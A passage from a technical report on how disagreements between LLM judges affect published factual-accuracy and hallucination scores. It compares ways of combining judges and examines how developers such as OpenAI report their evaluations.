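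*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found both random variation and stable differences in commercial judges' verdicts. Four judges compared answers ten times each at temperature zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, 0.13 percent of verdicts flipped between runs for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and at least 5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For Gemini, the main judge, the flips mostly averaged out, and the same models held the top ranks in all ten runs. Ayyagari also listed 15 pairs of models with an expected winner. In 12 of these pairs, the expected winner came out ahead in every Gemini run, but only 8 pairs had the expected winner ahead under every judge that evaluated them. Changing the judge therefore altered the conclusions more than rerunning the same judge did. The judges chose between whole answers, so the flip rates may not apply to factual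 claims.

Changing the grading scale can shift a judge's scores too. Li and colleagues had six models score the same items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, then converted the scores to a common range. An intraclass correlation of 1 would mean that the scale made no difference. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic and harmless statements, the correlation averaged 0.949. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it was 0.921 for Mistral but only 0.705 for DeepSeek. If a pipeline accepts every answer above a cutoff, such shifts can change which answers it accepts.

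Li and colleagues' own check gives some reason to doubt their conclusion that the scale matters more than random variation. On the 0 to 100 scale, Gemini's agreement with people ranged from 0.704 to 0.784 as the researchers changed the temperature. Switching between the three scales at the default temperature changed agreement by less than half as much. The judges also scored at a temperature of 1, so some of the difference between scales could be ordinary variation between runs.

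In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) varied the number of rules in the prompt. Six judges read 500 exchanges between a user and an AI model and decided whether the model had broken any of up to 57 rules from OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The judges also checked each rule in a separate call.

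In one exchange, a model told a parent that melatonin was generally considered safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked all 57 rules at once. Across all the exchanges, the combined verdict conflicted with the separate ones in roughly 10 to 30 percent of cases when two rules were checked together and in 40 to 80 percent when all 57 were.

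Almost every shift was toward leniency. Each call ran five times. The shift was statistically significant for 65 to 79 percent of the rules, depending on the judge, so random variation cannot explain it. A judge that checks facts, tone and formatting in one prompt may therefore accept more false claims than one that checks facts alone.

Part of the increase with more rules is arithmetic, because an exchange counts as having a violation if any one of the separate calls reports one. If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 1 percent of its separate calls, independently from rule to rule, it would report at least one in 44 percent of exchanges with 57 rules. The study has no correct verdicts to compare against, so the more lenient verdict may sometimes be the better one.

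### How far disputed claims move a score

In the 200-claim example, the two judges both accept 174 claims, both reject 10 and disagree on 16. Rejecting every disputed claim gives an accuracy score of 174/200, or 87 percent. Accepting them all gives 190/200, or 95 percent. The judges' own scores, 92 and 90 percent, differ by only 2 points.

The OECD claims show the same pattern in real data. If "not enough information" counts as a rejection, Qwen3 accepted 89.3 percent of the claims and Llama 90.4 percent. The score is 84.2 percent if a claim needs both judges' approval and 95.4 percent if it needs only one. The judges' individual scores therefore differ by about 1 point, while the combined score differs by about 11 points depending on how many approvals are required.

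The rule for disputed claims can reverse a finding. Rodrigues reran the trip-planning experiment with 40 trials in each condition and two Claude models as judges. Letting the agents read each other's work lowered the rate of asserted errors by 5.1 percentage points when only errors that both judges identified counted, but raised it by 1.6 points when errors that either judge identified counted. Both results were statistically significant, even though the judges agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.77.

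The range becomes much wider if the score is the share of answers with no errors. Suppose each answer contains ten claims and every claim has the same chance of acceptance, regardless of the verdicts on the other claims in the answer. The expected share of error-free answers is then

0.87¹⁰ ≈ 25% if the pipeline rejects every disputed claim

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% if it accepts every disputed claim

So the 8-point range for claims becomes about 35 points for answers. The independence assumption is doubtful, because a model that misunderstands a topic is likely to make several mistakes in the same answer. The next table shows the effect of other arrangements if the 200 claims came from 20 answers.

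| Where the rejected claims fall | Error-free answers, disputed claims rejected | Error-free answers, disputed claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of one another | About 25% | About 60% |
| In as few answers as possible | 85% | 95% |
| In as many answers as possible | 0% | 50% |
| All ten agreed rejections in one answer, each disputed claim in a separate answer | 15% | 95% |

If errors cluster in fewer answers, more answers are error-free. For example, suppose the pipeline accepts 95 percent of claims in half of the answers and 79 percent in the other half. The average is still 87 percent, but the expected share of error-free answers rises from 25 to 35 percent. Clustering can narrow the range, but it can also widen it, as in the bottom row, where the range grows to 80 points. A developer who has both sets of verdicts can avoid the assumption by counting the error-free answers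 under each rule.

The true accuracy could fall outside the range, because both judges may have accepted a false claim. People reviewed a sample of the OECD claims that both judges had marked true and rated 13 percent of the English ones "bad". Some of those may have been badly worded rather than false.

### Better rules or several right answers

One view is that these disputes are defects a developer should remove by improving the rule or the evidence. Many of the causes have an obvious remedy. The rule can specify how much rounding is acceptable and the date on which a claim must be true. The pipeline can split partial answers into separate claims and show both judges the same passages. The labels that separate assertion from attribution require no extra calls, since Rodrigues's judges needed one call per output with or without them.

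There is some evidence that such changes work. Once the revised prompt for the OECD claims allowed minor rounding, Llama marked only 1 percent of them false. Liao and colleagues reduced the conflict between combined and separate verdicts both by revising the rules and by training a judge.

Clearer instructions do not always make judges agree, however. Qwen3 kept rejecting rounded figures even when it received the same revised prompt as Llama. When Liao and colleagues required their judges to give a verdict on every rule before giving a final verdict, three became more consistent and two became less so. A judge can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Liao and colleagues used training to make the combined verdicts match the separate ones, but they consider the reverse equally valid.

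The other view is that some claims have more than one right verdict, and that forcing a judge to choose hides this. Guerdan and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, call this indeterminacy. They distinguish two ways of asking for a rating. With a forced choice, the rater picks one option. With a response set, the rater selects every option that is reasonable. Their model then divides the variation in forced-choice ratings into three parts:

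O = F(Eθ)

Here θ describes which sets of options raters would endorse after careful thought, E describes how often lapses of attention change those sets, and F describes how raters choose one option when they find several reasonable. O is the distribution of ratings that a researcher sees.

Suppose that 60 percent of raters think a claim can only be called correct, 20 percent think it can only be called incorrect, and 20 percent find both verdicts reasonable. If nobody makes a mistake, 80 percent of the ratings will be "correct" when the last group always chooses "correct", and 60 percent when it always chooses "incorrect". The raters' opinions are the same in both cases, but someone who sees only the forced-choice ratings cannot tell how much of the 20-point difference comes from how raters break ties. Two model judges could differ for the same reason, if one calls a rounded figure or a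 hedged claim correct when in doubt and the other calls it incorrect.

Guerdan and colleagues tested whether this affects the choice of judge by having five commercial models rate comments for toxicity. The judge that looked best under the usual method, which compares forced choices with a single human label, performed 34 percent worse than the judge their method selected. The difference is large, but judging toxicity depends more on opinion and context than judging most factual claims does. The researchers also assume that all raters have the same error rates, which may not hold when only some raters know the subject.

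For factual accuracy, the first view fits more of the causes of disagreement. A missing passage or an old reference answer is a fault in the pipeline, and reporting the resulting disagreement as indeterminacy would excuse a problem the developer could fix. The second view better fits hedged and partly true claims. The five Lenz models rarely all agreed on partly true claims, even though the company had removed ambiguous wording. A stricter rule could make the judges agree on these claims, but another developer could reasonably write a different rule and get a different score.

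A pipeline can sort disputed claims without committing to either view in advance. It first reruns both judges on these claims to find unstable verdicts, then gives both the same evidence and the clearer rule. Finally, it has each judge list every verdict it rates as defensible. If the two lists overlap, the claim may be indeterminate. If they do not, at least one judge is probably wrong, and a person or a third judge can recheck the claim. Suppose this settles six of the 16 disputed claims in the example, three as true and three as false, and leaves ten open. The score would then range from 88.5 to 93.5 percent instead of from 87 to 95.

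## Trials of ways to combine judges

A pipeline that publishes one accuracy score needs a rule for claims on which its judges disagree. In 2024, Pat Verga and colleagues proposed replacing one large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. In *LLM-FACETS*, Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) report that this panel outperformed a single leading model and cost up to seven times less. Later trials have had more mixed results, partly because developers use judges for different purposes.

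### Which errors each rule reduces

A pipeline with two judges can average their verdicts, so that a disputed claim counts as half accepted. It can instead accept a claim only if both judges accept it, or reject a claim only if both reject it. It can also send disputed claims to a third judge or a person.

Requiring both judges to accept a claim reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Suppose each judge accepts 30 percent of false claims and rejects 3 percent of true ones, and their errors are independent. Both judges accept 9 percent of false claims, and at least one rejects about 6 percent of true ones. If the pipeline instead rejects a claim only when both judges do, it rejects almost no true claims but accepts 51 percent of false ones. If the judges tend to make the same errors, the gains are smaller under either rule.

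The best rule therefore depends on whether the judges are too lenient or too strict, and their verdicts alone are not enough to tell. The verdicts on the 200 claims could come from two lenient judges if 84 percent of the claims are true, or from two strict judges if about 95 percent are true.

| Rule | Accuracy score | If the judges are lenient | If the judges are strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the verdicts | 91% | 7 points too high | 4 points too low |
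| Accept only if both accept | 87% | 3 points too high | 8 points too low |
| Reject only if both reject | 95% | 11 points too high | Almost exact |
| Send disputes to a third judge or person who is always right | 87% or 95% | 3 points too high | Almost exact |

Even a perfect third judge leaves the score 3 points too high in the lenient case, because the other two judges accepted the same six false claims and the third judge never checked them.

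Adding weaker judges can also make the verdicts worse. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the median of three judges' scores was less accurate than the best single judge, by 12.8 percentage points on one dataset and 8.0 on another. Hossain and colleagues found that the better voting method depends on whether errors are shared by most of a panel or concentrated in a small group. They advise using trusted examples to choose the method before applying it to new data.

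### A third judge for disputed answers

Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, tested a rule that uses a third judge only when the first two disagree. Badshah, Moustafa and Sajjad (2025), in *CLEV*, later published the same design under a new name. It has three steps:

1. Two primary judges, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, each receive the question, a reference answer and the response, and mark the response true or false.
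2. If the verdicts match, that verdict is final.
3. If they differ, GPT-3.5-turbo marks the response independently, and the majority of the three verdicts is final.

With only two possible verdicts, the third judge always settles a disagreement between the first two. Calling it only for those disagreements gives the same verdicts as a majority vote of all three with fewer calls, because a third vote cannot overturn two matching ones.

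In the test, five models each answered 300 questions from each of five collections: AmbigQA, FreshQA, HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The primary judges disagreed on 1,318 of the 7,500 answers, so the pipeline needed the third judge for 17.6 percent of them. Disagreement was highest on FreshQA, which includes questions about recent events, and reached 44.3 percent for one model. At that rate, the two judges' error rates must average at least 22 percent. Llama accepted 51.7 percent of GPT-3.5's answers to FreshQA and Mistral accepted 83.3 percent, while people accepted 70.7 percent.

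The combined verdicts matched human labels well. The human label for each answer was the majority verdict of three graduate students. Badshah and Sajjad report Cohen's kappa for four of the tested models on every collection except FreshQA. Kappa ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 on three collections and from 0.68 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, where most answers were correct. In all 16 comparisons, the combined verdicts had a higher kappa than any of five single judges. On Llama's answers to Natural Questions, for example, kappa was 0.93 for the combination and 0.83 for the best single judge.

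A majority vote of three judges can be more accurate than each of them only if they rarely misjudge the same answers. That was evidently true of these three older models, which had reference answers. Hossain and colleagues found that the mistakes of current leading models overlap much more, so a panel of those would probably gain less. Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5 were also among the five tested models, so each judged some of its own answers.

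Changing the third judge made little difference in the two cases that can be compared. Badshah and Sajjad replaced GPT-3.5 with a DeepSeek model and measured macro F1, an accuracy measure that gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. Macro F1 rose from 0.887 to 0.912 on GPT-3.5's answers to TriviaQA and fell from 0.917 to 0.914 on Llama's answers to FreshQA.

The rule cannot correct errors that the primary judges share, because the third judge never reviews an answer on which they agree. If both judges are wrong on 12 of the 184 agreed claims, as in the earlier example, a perfect third judge would settle all 16 disputes correctly, but the 12 errors would remain. The final error rate would be 6 percent, compared with an average of 10 percent for the two judges. A full vote would not correct the 12 errors either, but it would record any on which the third judge dissented.

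### People as the third judge

Sending only disputes to people has the same limitation. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people reviewed up to 100 items on which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the dataset's own label did not all agree. They did not review the items on which all three agreed, which made up 82.55 percent of one collection of summaries and 84.75 percent of another.

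Based on the published accuracy figures, and assuming yes/no verdicts, the two judges agreed with each other but contradicted the label on about 9 percent of items in each collection. They disagreed with each other on about 8.5 percent of items in the first collection and 6 percent in the second. Sending people only the items on which the judges disagreed would therefore have missed more than half of those that qualified for review. The reviewers could see the dataset's label and both models' reasons, which may have influenced their decisions.

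*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which used JEV and GPT-6 as its two judges, also had people check both kinds of item, along with a control group. On disputed items, people agreed with GPT-6 more often than the benchmark's labels did, which was enough to shift the comparison by 1.7 points of accuracy on one task and 3.3 on another. Errors in a benchmark's labels can therefore affect which judge looks better.

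### A minority veto and a correction for lenient judges

A larger panel offers a compromise between majority voting and letting any one judge reject. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, a team mostly from the National University of Singapore, tested such a panel in *Beyond Consensus* (2025), using feedback about computer code. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by school students, and the same models judged whether each comment was valid. People labelled all the comments from six of the models. The score was the share of comments that were valid, which has the same form as an accuracy score, although the judges were not checking factual claims.

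A judge's true positive rate is the share of valid comments it accepts, and its true negative rate is the share of invalid comments it rejects. Most of the judges had a true positive rate above 96 percent and a true negative rate below 25 percent, so they accepted more than three-quarters of the invalid comments. Because only about 7.5 percent of comments were invalid, such a judge could still look accurate overall.

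| Method | Maximum error in the estimated share of valid comments |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 points |
| Majority vote, with missing verdicts | 14.8 points |
| Majority vote, after repairs to the data | 4.8 points |
| Veto by any 4 of the 14 judges, after repairs | 2.8 points |
| Fitted correction, no human labels | 15.8 points |
| Fitted correction, five human-labelled datasets | 1.2 points |

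Majority voting helped little at first, in large part because 9.7 percent of verdicts were missing or unusable. A comment needed eight acceptances to pass, so a missing verdict counted against it. Matching up badly formatted replies cut the missing share to 3.5 percent and the maximum error by 10 points. The veto is less sensitive to missing verdicts because it counts rejections rather than acceptances.

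The veto estimated the share of valid comments closely, even though it missed most of the invalid ones. It had a true positive rate of 95.5 percent and a true negative rate of 30.9 percent. Among 1,000 comments of which 925 are valid, it would reject about 42 valid ones and accept about 52 invalid ones. These errors nearly cancel, so the estimated share is 93.5 percent when the true share is 92.5 percent. But only about 23 of the roughly 65 comments it rejects would be invalid. More than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught them.

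The fitted correction estimates how lenient each judge is and adjusts for it. If g is the share of items that are valid, t is a judge's true positive rate and n is its true negative rate, the judge accepts

P = g × t + (1 − g) × (1 − n)

The first term is the valid items it accepts, and the second is the invalid ones it lets through. Suppose t is 97 percent, n is 25 percent and 90 percent of items are valid. The judge accepts 87.3 + 7.5 = 94.8 percent of them. Someone who knows both rates can work backwards from the judge's score:

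g = (P + n − 1) / (t + n − 1) = 0.198 / 0.22 = 90%

With a judge this lenient, small mistakes change the result a lot. If a researcher put n at 20 percent instead of 25, the same score would give an estimate of 87 percent.

Jain and colleagues reduce this sensitivity by fitting all the judges together. Their method uses the 196 acceptance rates from 14 judges and 14 tested models to estimate the share of valid comments for each model and two rates for each judge, 42 numbers in all. It searches for values that reproduce the acceptance rates while staying close to the values known from human labels. Without human labels it did badly, because the acceptance rates alone do not show whether the models are good or the judges lenient. Human labels for all the comments from one model were enough for it to match the best voting rule.

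Fitting used five of the six labelled datasets and left one for testing, so the 1.2 points is an average of errors on one model at a time, while the veto's 2.8 points is the largest of six errors. The fitted method assumes that a judge has the same two rates for every model it grades, which self-preference would violate. Labelling comments from five of the models took about 200 hours of human work. The veto needs labels too, since the researchers used them to find that four was the best threshold.

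### Requiring every run to fail an item

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 automated checks at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. In each check, a judge looks for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or a reply that breaks off. Analysts read the flagged responses and decide whether the product needs changing. Most flags were false alarms. When a second model re-examined 140,000 failures from 2.5 million verdicts, it did not confirm 94 percent of them. After a supplier updated one judge model, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97 to 11 percent in a day, although the responses had not become less accurate.

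The company now runs many of its judges up to five times, with the same model and rubric. The runs stop at the first pass, so a response fails only if every run fails it. Under the Singapore veto, by contrast, an item could be rejected even if 10 of 14 judges accepted it.

This suited MagicSchool because real failures were rare and its analysts had limited time. Suppose 10 of 10,000 responses contain a real failure, and a judge catches nine of them but also flags 2 percent of the sound responses. The analysts receive about 209 flags, of which nine are real failures. Letting any of several runs raise a flag would produce even more. Missing some borderline failures matters less here because separate safeguards operate while students and teachers use the product. Rohlfs and colleagues say that their rule would be wrong for front-line moderation. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studied database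 code for settings where safety comes first, and used a panel that accepts code only if every judge accepts it.

On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, and the share that were real failures rose from 0.6 to 48.9 percent. But the company had also changed some judge models and softened many rubrics, and repeated runs probably account for only a small part of the improvement. Running three of the checks three times instead of once reduced flags by about 40 percent. If false alarms were independent from run to run, nearly all would have disappeared. Rohlfs and colleagues' records suggest that the rubric changes were the main cause of the improvement. The factual accuracy check ended up with a single run, yet the number of cases it flagged fell from about 48 to one.

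The number of confirmed failures rose from 24 to 43. Requiring unanimous failure can only remove flags, so the increase must come from the other changes or from differences in how the researchers checked the two sets of flags. They also tuned the checks on the same benchmark, so results on new cases might be worse. As a safeguard, they tested the checks on 570 invented severe failures, and the final versions caught all of them. Those failures were deliberately obvious, so the test is weak evidence of how well the checks catch borderline ones.

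A developer who used this rule for a published accuracy score would resolve every doubt in the tested model's favor. In the example with 200 claims, the rule produces the 95 percent score.

### Discounting judges that vote alike

Ordinary voting treats each verdict as separate evidence. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and three judges, each right 80 percent of the time, all accept it. If their errors are independent, the odds that the claim is true are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or about 98 percent. If the judges are effectively copies, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

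Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, developed a method at Amazon for judges between these extremes. Physicists use Ising models to describe magnets, in which each atom points up or down and influences the others. Here each judge's verdict takes the place of an atom. With x equal to 1 if a judge accepts a claim and 0 if it rejects it, the method calculates

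log-odds that the claim is true = b + Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ cⱼₖxⱼxₖ

The number b is a starting point, each a is the weight of one judge's acceptance, and each c is an adjustment applied when both judges in a pair accept. If two judges tend to accept the same false claims, their c is negative and their joint acceptance counts for less. In a simpler version, each pair's tendency to agree is equally strong for true and false claims. The pair terms then cancel, leaving a weighted vote whose weights already account for the correlations.

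The method needs no human labels. It starts with provisional verdicts, estimates each judge's tendencies from them, uses those estimates to revise the verdicts, and repeats. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested it with ten judges on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a news summary is correct.

| Method | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
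| Plain majority vote | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted vote that assumes independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
| Ising model, simpler version | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Ising model, full version | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

Of the three tasks, the summaries come closest to testing factual accuracy, because the dataset's creators added factual errors to about half of them. The full model beat the plain majority vote by 24 points on this task, but an ordinary weighted vote achieved most of that gain, and allowing for correlation added 6 or 7 points. On the other two tasks, allowing for correlation accounted for nearly all of the improvement.

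Kohli found that nine judges supplied only about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and argues that no weighting scheme can make up for the missing independence. The Amazon results are compatible with this, since the method extracts more from the same verdicts without making the judges more independent. The comparisons also differ, because the table compares the method with other ways of voting, whereas Kohli compared panels with their best single judge.

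The method is of little use to a pipeline with two judges and no human labels. The full version would have seven unknowns (two tendencies for each judge, two pair effects and the share of true claims), but the two judges' verdicts provide only three independent numbers.

### Costs and the record of disagreement

A pipeline can save money by stopping once the outcome is certain, but it will then miss some of the disagreement between judges. The table shows this tradeoff for the 200 claims, with judge A going first.

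| Procedure | Model verdicts needed | Disputed claims on record |
|---|---|---|
| Run both judges on every claim | 400 | 16 |
| Run both judges, then a third on disputes | 416 | 16 |
| Accept only if both accept, stopping at the first rejection | 384 | 10 |
| Reject only if both reject, stopping at the first acceptance | 216 | 6 |

The last procedure takes little compute because most claims pass immediately, and MagicSchool's average was also close to one run per case. The company keeps split verdicts as "minority reports" outside the main queue. But if the first run passes a response that the next four would have failed, the pipeline records no dispute.

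Calling the third judge only for disputes saved Badshah and Sajjad very little money. They estimate that its 1,318 verdicts cost $0.59, so verdicts on all 7,500 answers would have cost about $3.40. The saving would matter more with an expensive judge that had to read long evidence. The Singapore and Amazon methods need a panel's verdicts on every item, and the Singapore correction also needs human labels.

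If a developer averages the judges' scores, as FACTS Grounding does, and also publishes each judge's score, readers can see the gap between the scores but not the disagreements on individual answers that cancelled out. LLM-FACETS, an open-source tool that Lucas and colleagues built for people who do not write code, shows each judge's score and reasoning for every item, along with the mean or median and the spread between the judges. A developer who uses a third judge can publish the share of answers that needed one, which takes no extra model calls.

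## What developers and leaderboards publish

Most readers see a new model's accuracy figures in the launch post or in press reports. Any details about the judge are usually in the system card, the developer's longer report on how it tested the model. OpenAI's system cards now contain less detail about how factual accuracy was judged than they did in 2025.

### OpenAI's cards since GPT-5

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from a single judge with web access, which checked responses to typical ChatGPT prompts for major and minor factual errors. The share of claims with any error was 65 percent lower for GPT-5's reasoning model than for its predecessor, o3, and the share of responses with at least one major error was 78 percent lower. For the faster model without extended reasoning, the reductions relative to GPT-4o were 26 and 44 percent. The size of the reduction therefore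 depended on whether OpenAI counted claims or responses and whether it included minor errors, even though the judge was the same.

OpenAI also had people check claims that the judge had extracted, and they agreed with the judge on 75 percent of the claims. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the judge tended to identify more real errors than the people had, and it took this as a reason to trust the judge.

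The 75 percent agreement rate is hard to interpret without the four counts behind it. People and the judge can disagree on a quarter of the claims only if their rejection rates add up to at least 25 percent. For example, if the judge rejected 30 of every 100 claims and people rejected 15, with 10 in common, Cohen's kappa would be 0.31. If both rejected half of the claims, kappa would be 0.5 at the same agreement rate. OpenAI may have deliberately included many rejected claims in the check, which would be sensible, but then the agreement rate doesn't apply to ordinary traffic.

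Inspecting only the disagreements could show whether the judge or the people did better, but it could not reveal the errors they shared.

The GPT-5 card describes the judge in its second test more fully. Models answered questions from LongFact, which asks for detailed accounts of people, places and concepts, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. OpenAI's o3 listed the factual claims in each answer. Separate instances of o3 then checked the claims on the web in batches of ten and marked each one true, false or unsure. OpenAI printed the prompts in an appendix, so another team could run the same procedure with a different judge.

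GPT-5's reasoning model made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 in this test. Self-preference is unlikely to explain the gap, since o3 graded its own answers and would presumably have favored them. The "unsure" verdicts are more likely to cause trouble for anyone repeating the test. If a judge marks 90 claims true, 4 false and 6 unsure, the error rate is 4 percent if unsure claims count as accurate, 10 percent if they count as errors and 4.3 percent if the pipeline drops them.

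By 2026, OpenAI had moved to a different test. The hallucination section of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often the new model made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three new models, made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used the same two measures and reported substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol made. OpenAI kept the section's heading in two October documents, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

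| OpenAI's test | Unit scored | Judge | Human check | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 card, ChatGPT prompts | Claims and responses | One model with web access | 75% agreement on claims | Not given |
| GPT-5 card, LongFact and FActScore | Claims | o3 with web access | Not described | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 card, flagged conversations | Responses and flagged errors | Not described | Not described | Not given |
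| GPT-6 Astra card, flagged conversations | Responses and flagged errors | Not described | Not described | Not given |

The flag points the judge to one statement that a user considered false, so checking whether a new response repeats that statement should be easier than searching the whole response for errors. But users can also flag true statements, and a model that correctly repeats one would seem to be making an error.

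Selecting flagged conversations also gives newer models an advantage unrelated to the judge. Suppose two models each make errors in 10 percent of conversations, but mostly in different ones. On a test built from the older model's errors, that model will repeat many of them, while the newer model will still fail only about 10 percent of the time. The effect should be largest for the specific error that the user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit this pattern, though a real improvement could also produce it. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in ordinary use, but that warning doesn't cover comparisons between models.

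### A judge with low precision

In the alignment section of the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI is unusually open about a weak judge. To forecast how Sol would behave after release, OpenAI had it write a new final reply to past GPT-5.5 conversations, and had GPT-5.5 do the same for comparison. Model judges then labeled the results for several kinds of misconduct, including fabricated facts. OpenAI was not very worried by the increases it found, partly because fabricated facts were very rare and the judge for that category "is known to have lower precision".

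A judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, tends to be low when real failures are rare, as they were at MagicSchool. If 100 of every 100,000 replies contain a fabricated fact, a judge that catches 90 of them but also flags 0.5 percent of the sound replies will produce roughly 590 flags, of which only 15 percent will be correct.

The number of flags from such a judge hardly distinguishes a large change in the model from a small change in the judge's strictness. If fabrications doubled to 200, the flags would rise by about 15 percent. If fabrications stayed at 100 but the judge flagged 0.6 percent of the sound replies instead of 0.5 percent, perhaps because the new model's style was less familiar, the flags would rise by about 17 percent.

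OpenAI is right to be cautious about an increase measured this way, and a decrease measured with the same judge would deserve equal caution. Requiring a second judge to flag the same reply would help mainly if the two judges wrongly flagged different replies.

### A hallucination rate that changed twice

The most widely repeated figure from the Astra launch came from OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, not from the hallucination section of the card. The post lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.2 percent. The Next Web (2026) reported this as a fall in Astra's hallucination rate.

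The benchmark probably measures misleading claims that a model makes about its own capabilities, rather than false statements about the world. It appears in the post's table of alignment results, and the accompanying text describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of such claims. OpenAI writes that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do, which roughly matches the ratio of 12.2 to 4.2. A model could do well on this test and still get many dates and names wrong.

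OpenAI also changed the published rates. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the post. On the afternoon of September 3, the rates were 4.2 percent for Astra and 12.2 percent for Sol. By 5:20 p.m. they were 2 and 9.4 percent, and by the following evening OpenAI had restored the original figures.

| | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Difference | Reduction |
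|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and later versions | 4.2% | 12.2% | 8.0 points | 66% |
| Version in between | 2.0% | 9.4% | 7.4 points | 79% |

Whatever changed affected both models by a similar number of points, so the difference between them barely moved, but the ratio changed a lot. With the middle set of figures, OpenAI could have written that Astra was nearly five times less likely to make such claims. The difference in points is therefore less sensitive to changes in the scoring than the percentage reduction, at least when the rates are this low.

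OpenAI told Forlini in general terms that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, listed similar sources of variation, including randomness in the judge. Forlini's reporting does not show that the judge caused this change.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained to Forlini that OpenAI had published almost no details about the benchmark, not even the number of test items. The margin of error for a rate of 4.2 percent depends on that number. With 500 independent items, the 95 percent margin would be about 1.8 points, so a drop to 2 percent would fall just outside it. With 5,000 items, the margin would be about 0.6 points, and sampling error could not explain the drop.

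The post's scores are also each model's best at any effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons. The best of several scores has probably benefited from random error. If a model were equally good at five settings and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of the five would be about 0.6 points too favorable on average. Some of that error can come from the judge. The advantage disappears from a comparison only if the other model was scored at as many settings.

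OpenAI handled later corrections better in the system card than in the launch post. It added a dated change log to the card, which records that on September 22 it revised Astra's scores on the medical test HealthBench because the earlier runs had been misconfigured. Chen told Forlini he would like companies to report what changed in an assessment whenever they revise a score.

### Correct, incorrect and unsure

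For short questions with a single right answer, developers can report wrong answers separately from unanswered questions. The GPT-5 system card gives an accuracy rate and a hallucination rate for SimpleQA. These figures make sense if both are shares of all the questions and the model left the rest unanswered.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
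| GPT-5 (reasoning) | 55% | 40% | 5% | +15 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | +8 |
| GPT-5 mini (reasoning) | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate than its successor, GPT-5 mini, but it answered three-quarters of the questions incorrectly, while GPT-5 mini declined to answer about half of them. Most users would surely prefer GPT-5 mini. Subtracting incorrect answers from correct ones puts it ahead, although this gives equal weight to the harm of a wrong answer and the benefit of a right one.

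Anthropic's cards also weigh incorrect answers against correct ones. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested the model in twelve languages on ECLeKTic, a Google dataset of questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. The model was wrong on 12.1 percent of questions, the lowest rate among the Claude models compared, and unsure on 55.2 percent. That leaves about 32.7 percent correct, or a net score (correct minus incorrect) of about +21. The model mostly recognised what it did not know, but a reader who saw only the 32.7 percent would think it had done poorly.

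Disagreements between judges affect a net score (correct answers minus incorrect ones) more than they affect accuracy. If one judge marks an answer correct and another marks it incorrect, accuracy changes by one answer and the net score by two. If the judges disagree about whether "I think it was 1932, but I can't be certain" counts as an attempt, the net score can change even if accuracy doesn't.

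Judges rarely disagree on this kind of question. In two studies, they agreed 98.2 percent of the time. The remaining 1.8 percent could still shift accuracy by up to 1.8 points and the net score by up to 3.6. The one-point gain in accuracy from o3 to GPT-5 could therefore come from the choice of judge, but the seven-point gain in the net score is too large for that. So the evidence that GPT-5 makes fewer wrong statements is stronger than the evidence that it knows more.

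### Scoring rivals' models

A developer that compares its model with a rival's has to worry about self-preference. In the Astra launch post, OpenAI reports scores on HealthBench Professional, the version of HealthBench for clinicians. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used its own GPT-5.4 as the judge, following the benchmark's intended procedure. Astra scored 63.4 percent, Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.5 percent.

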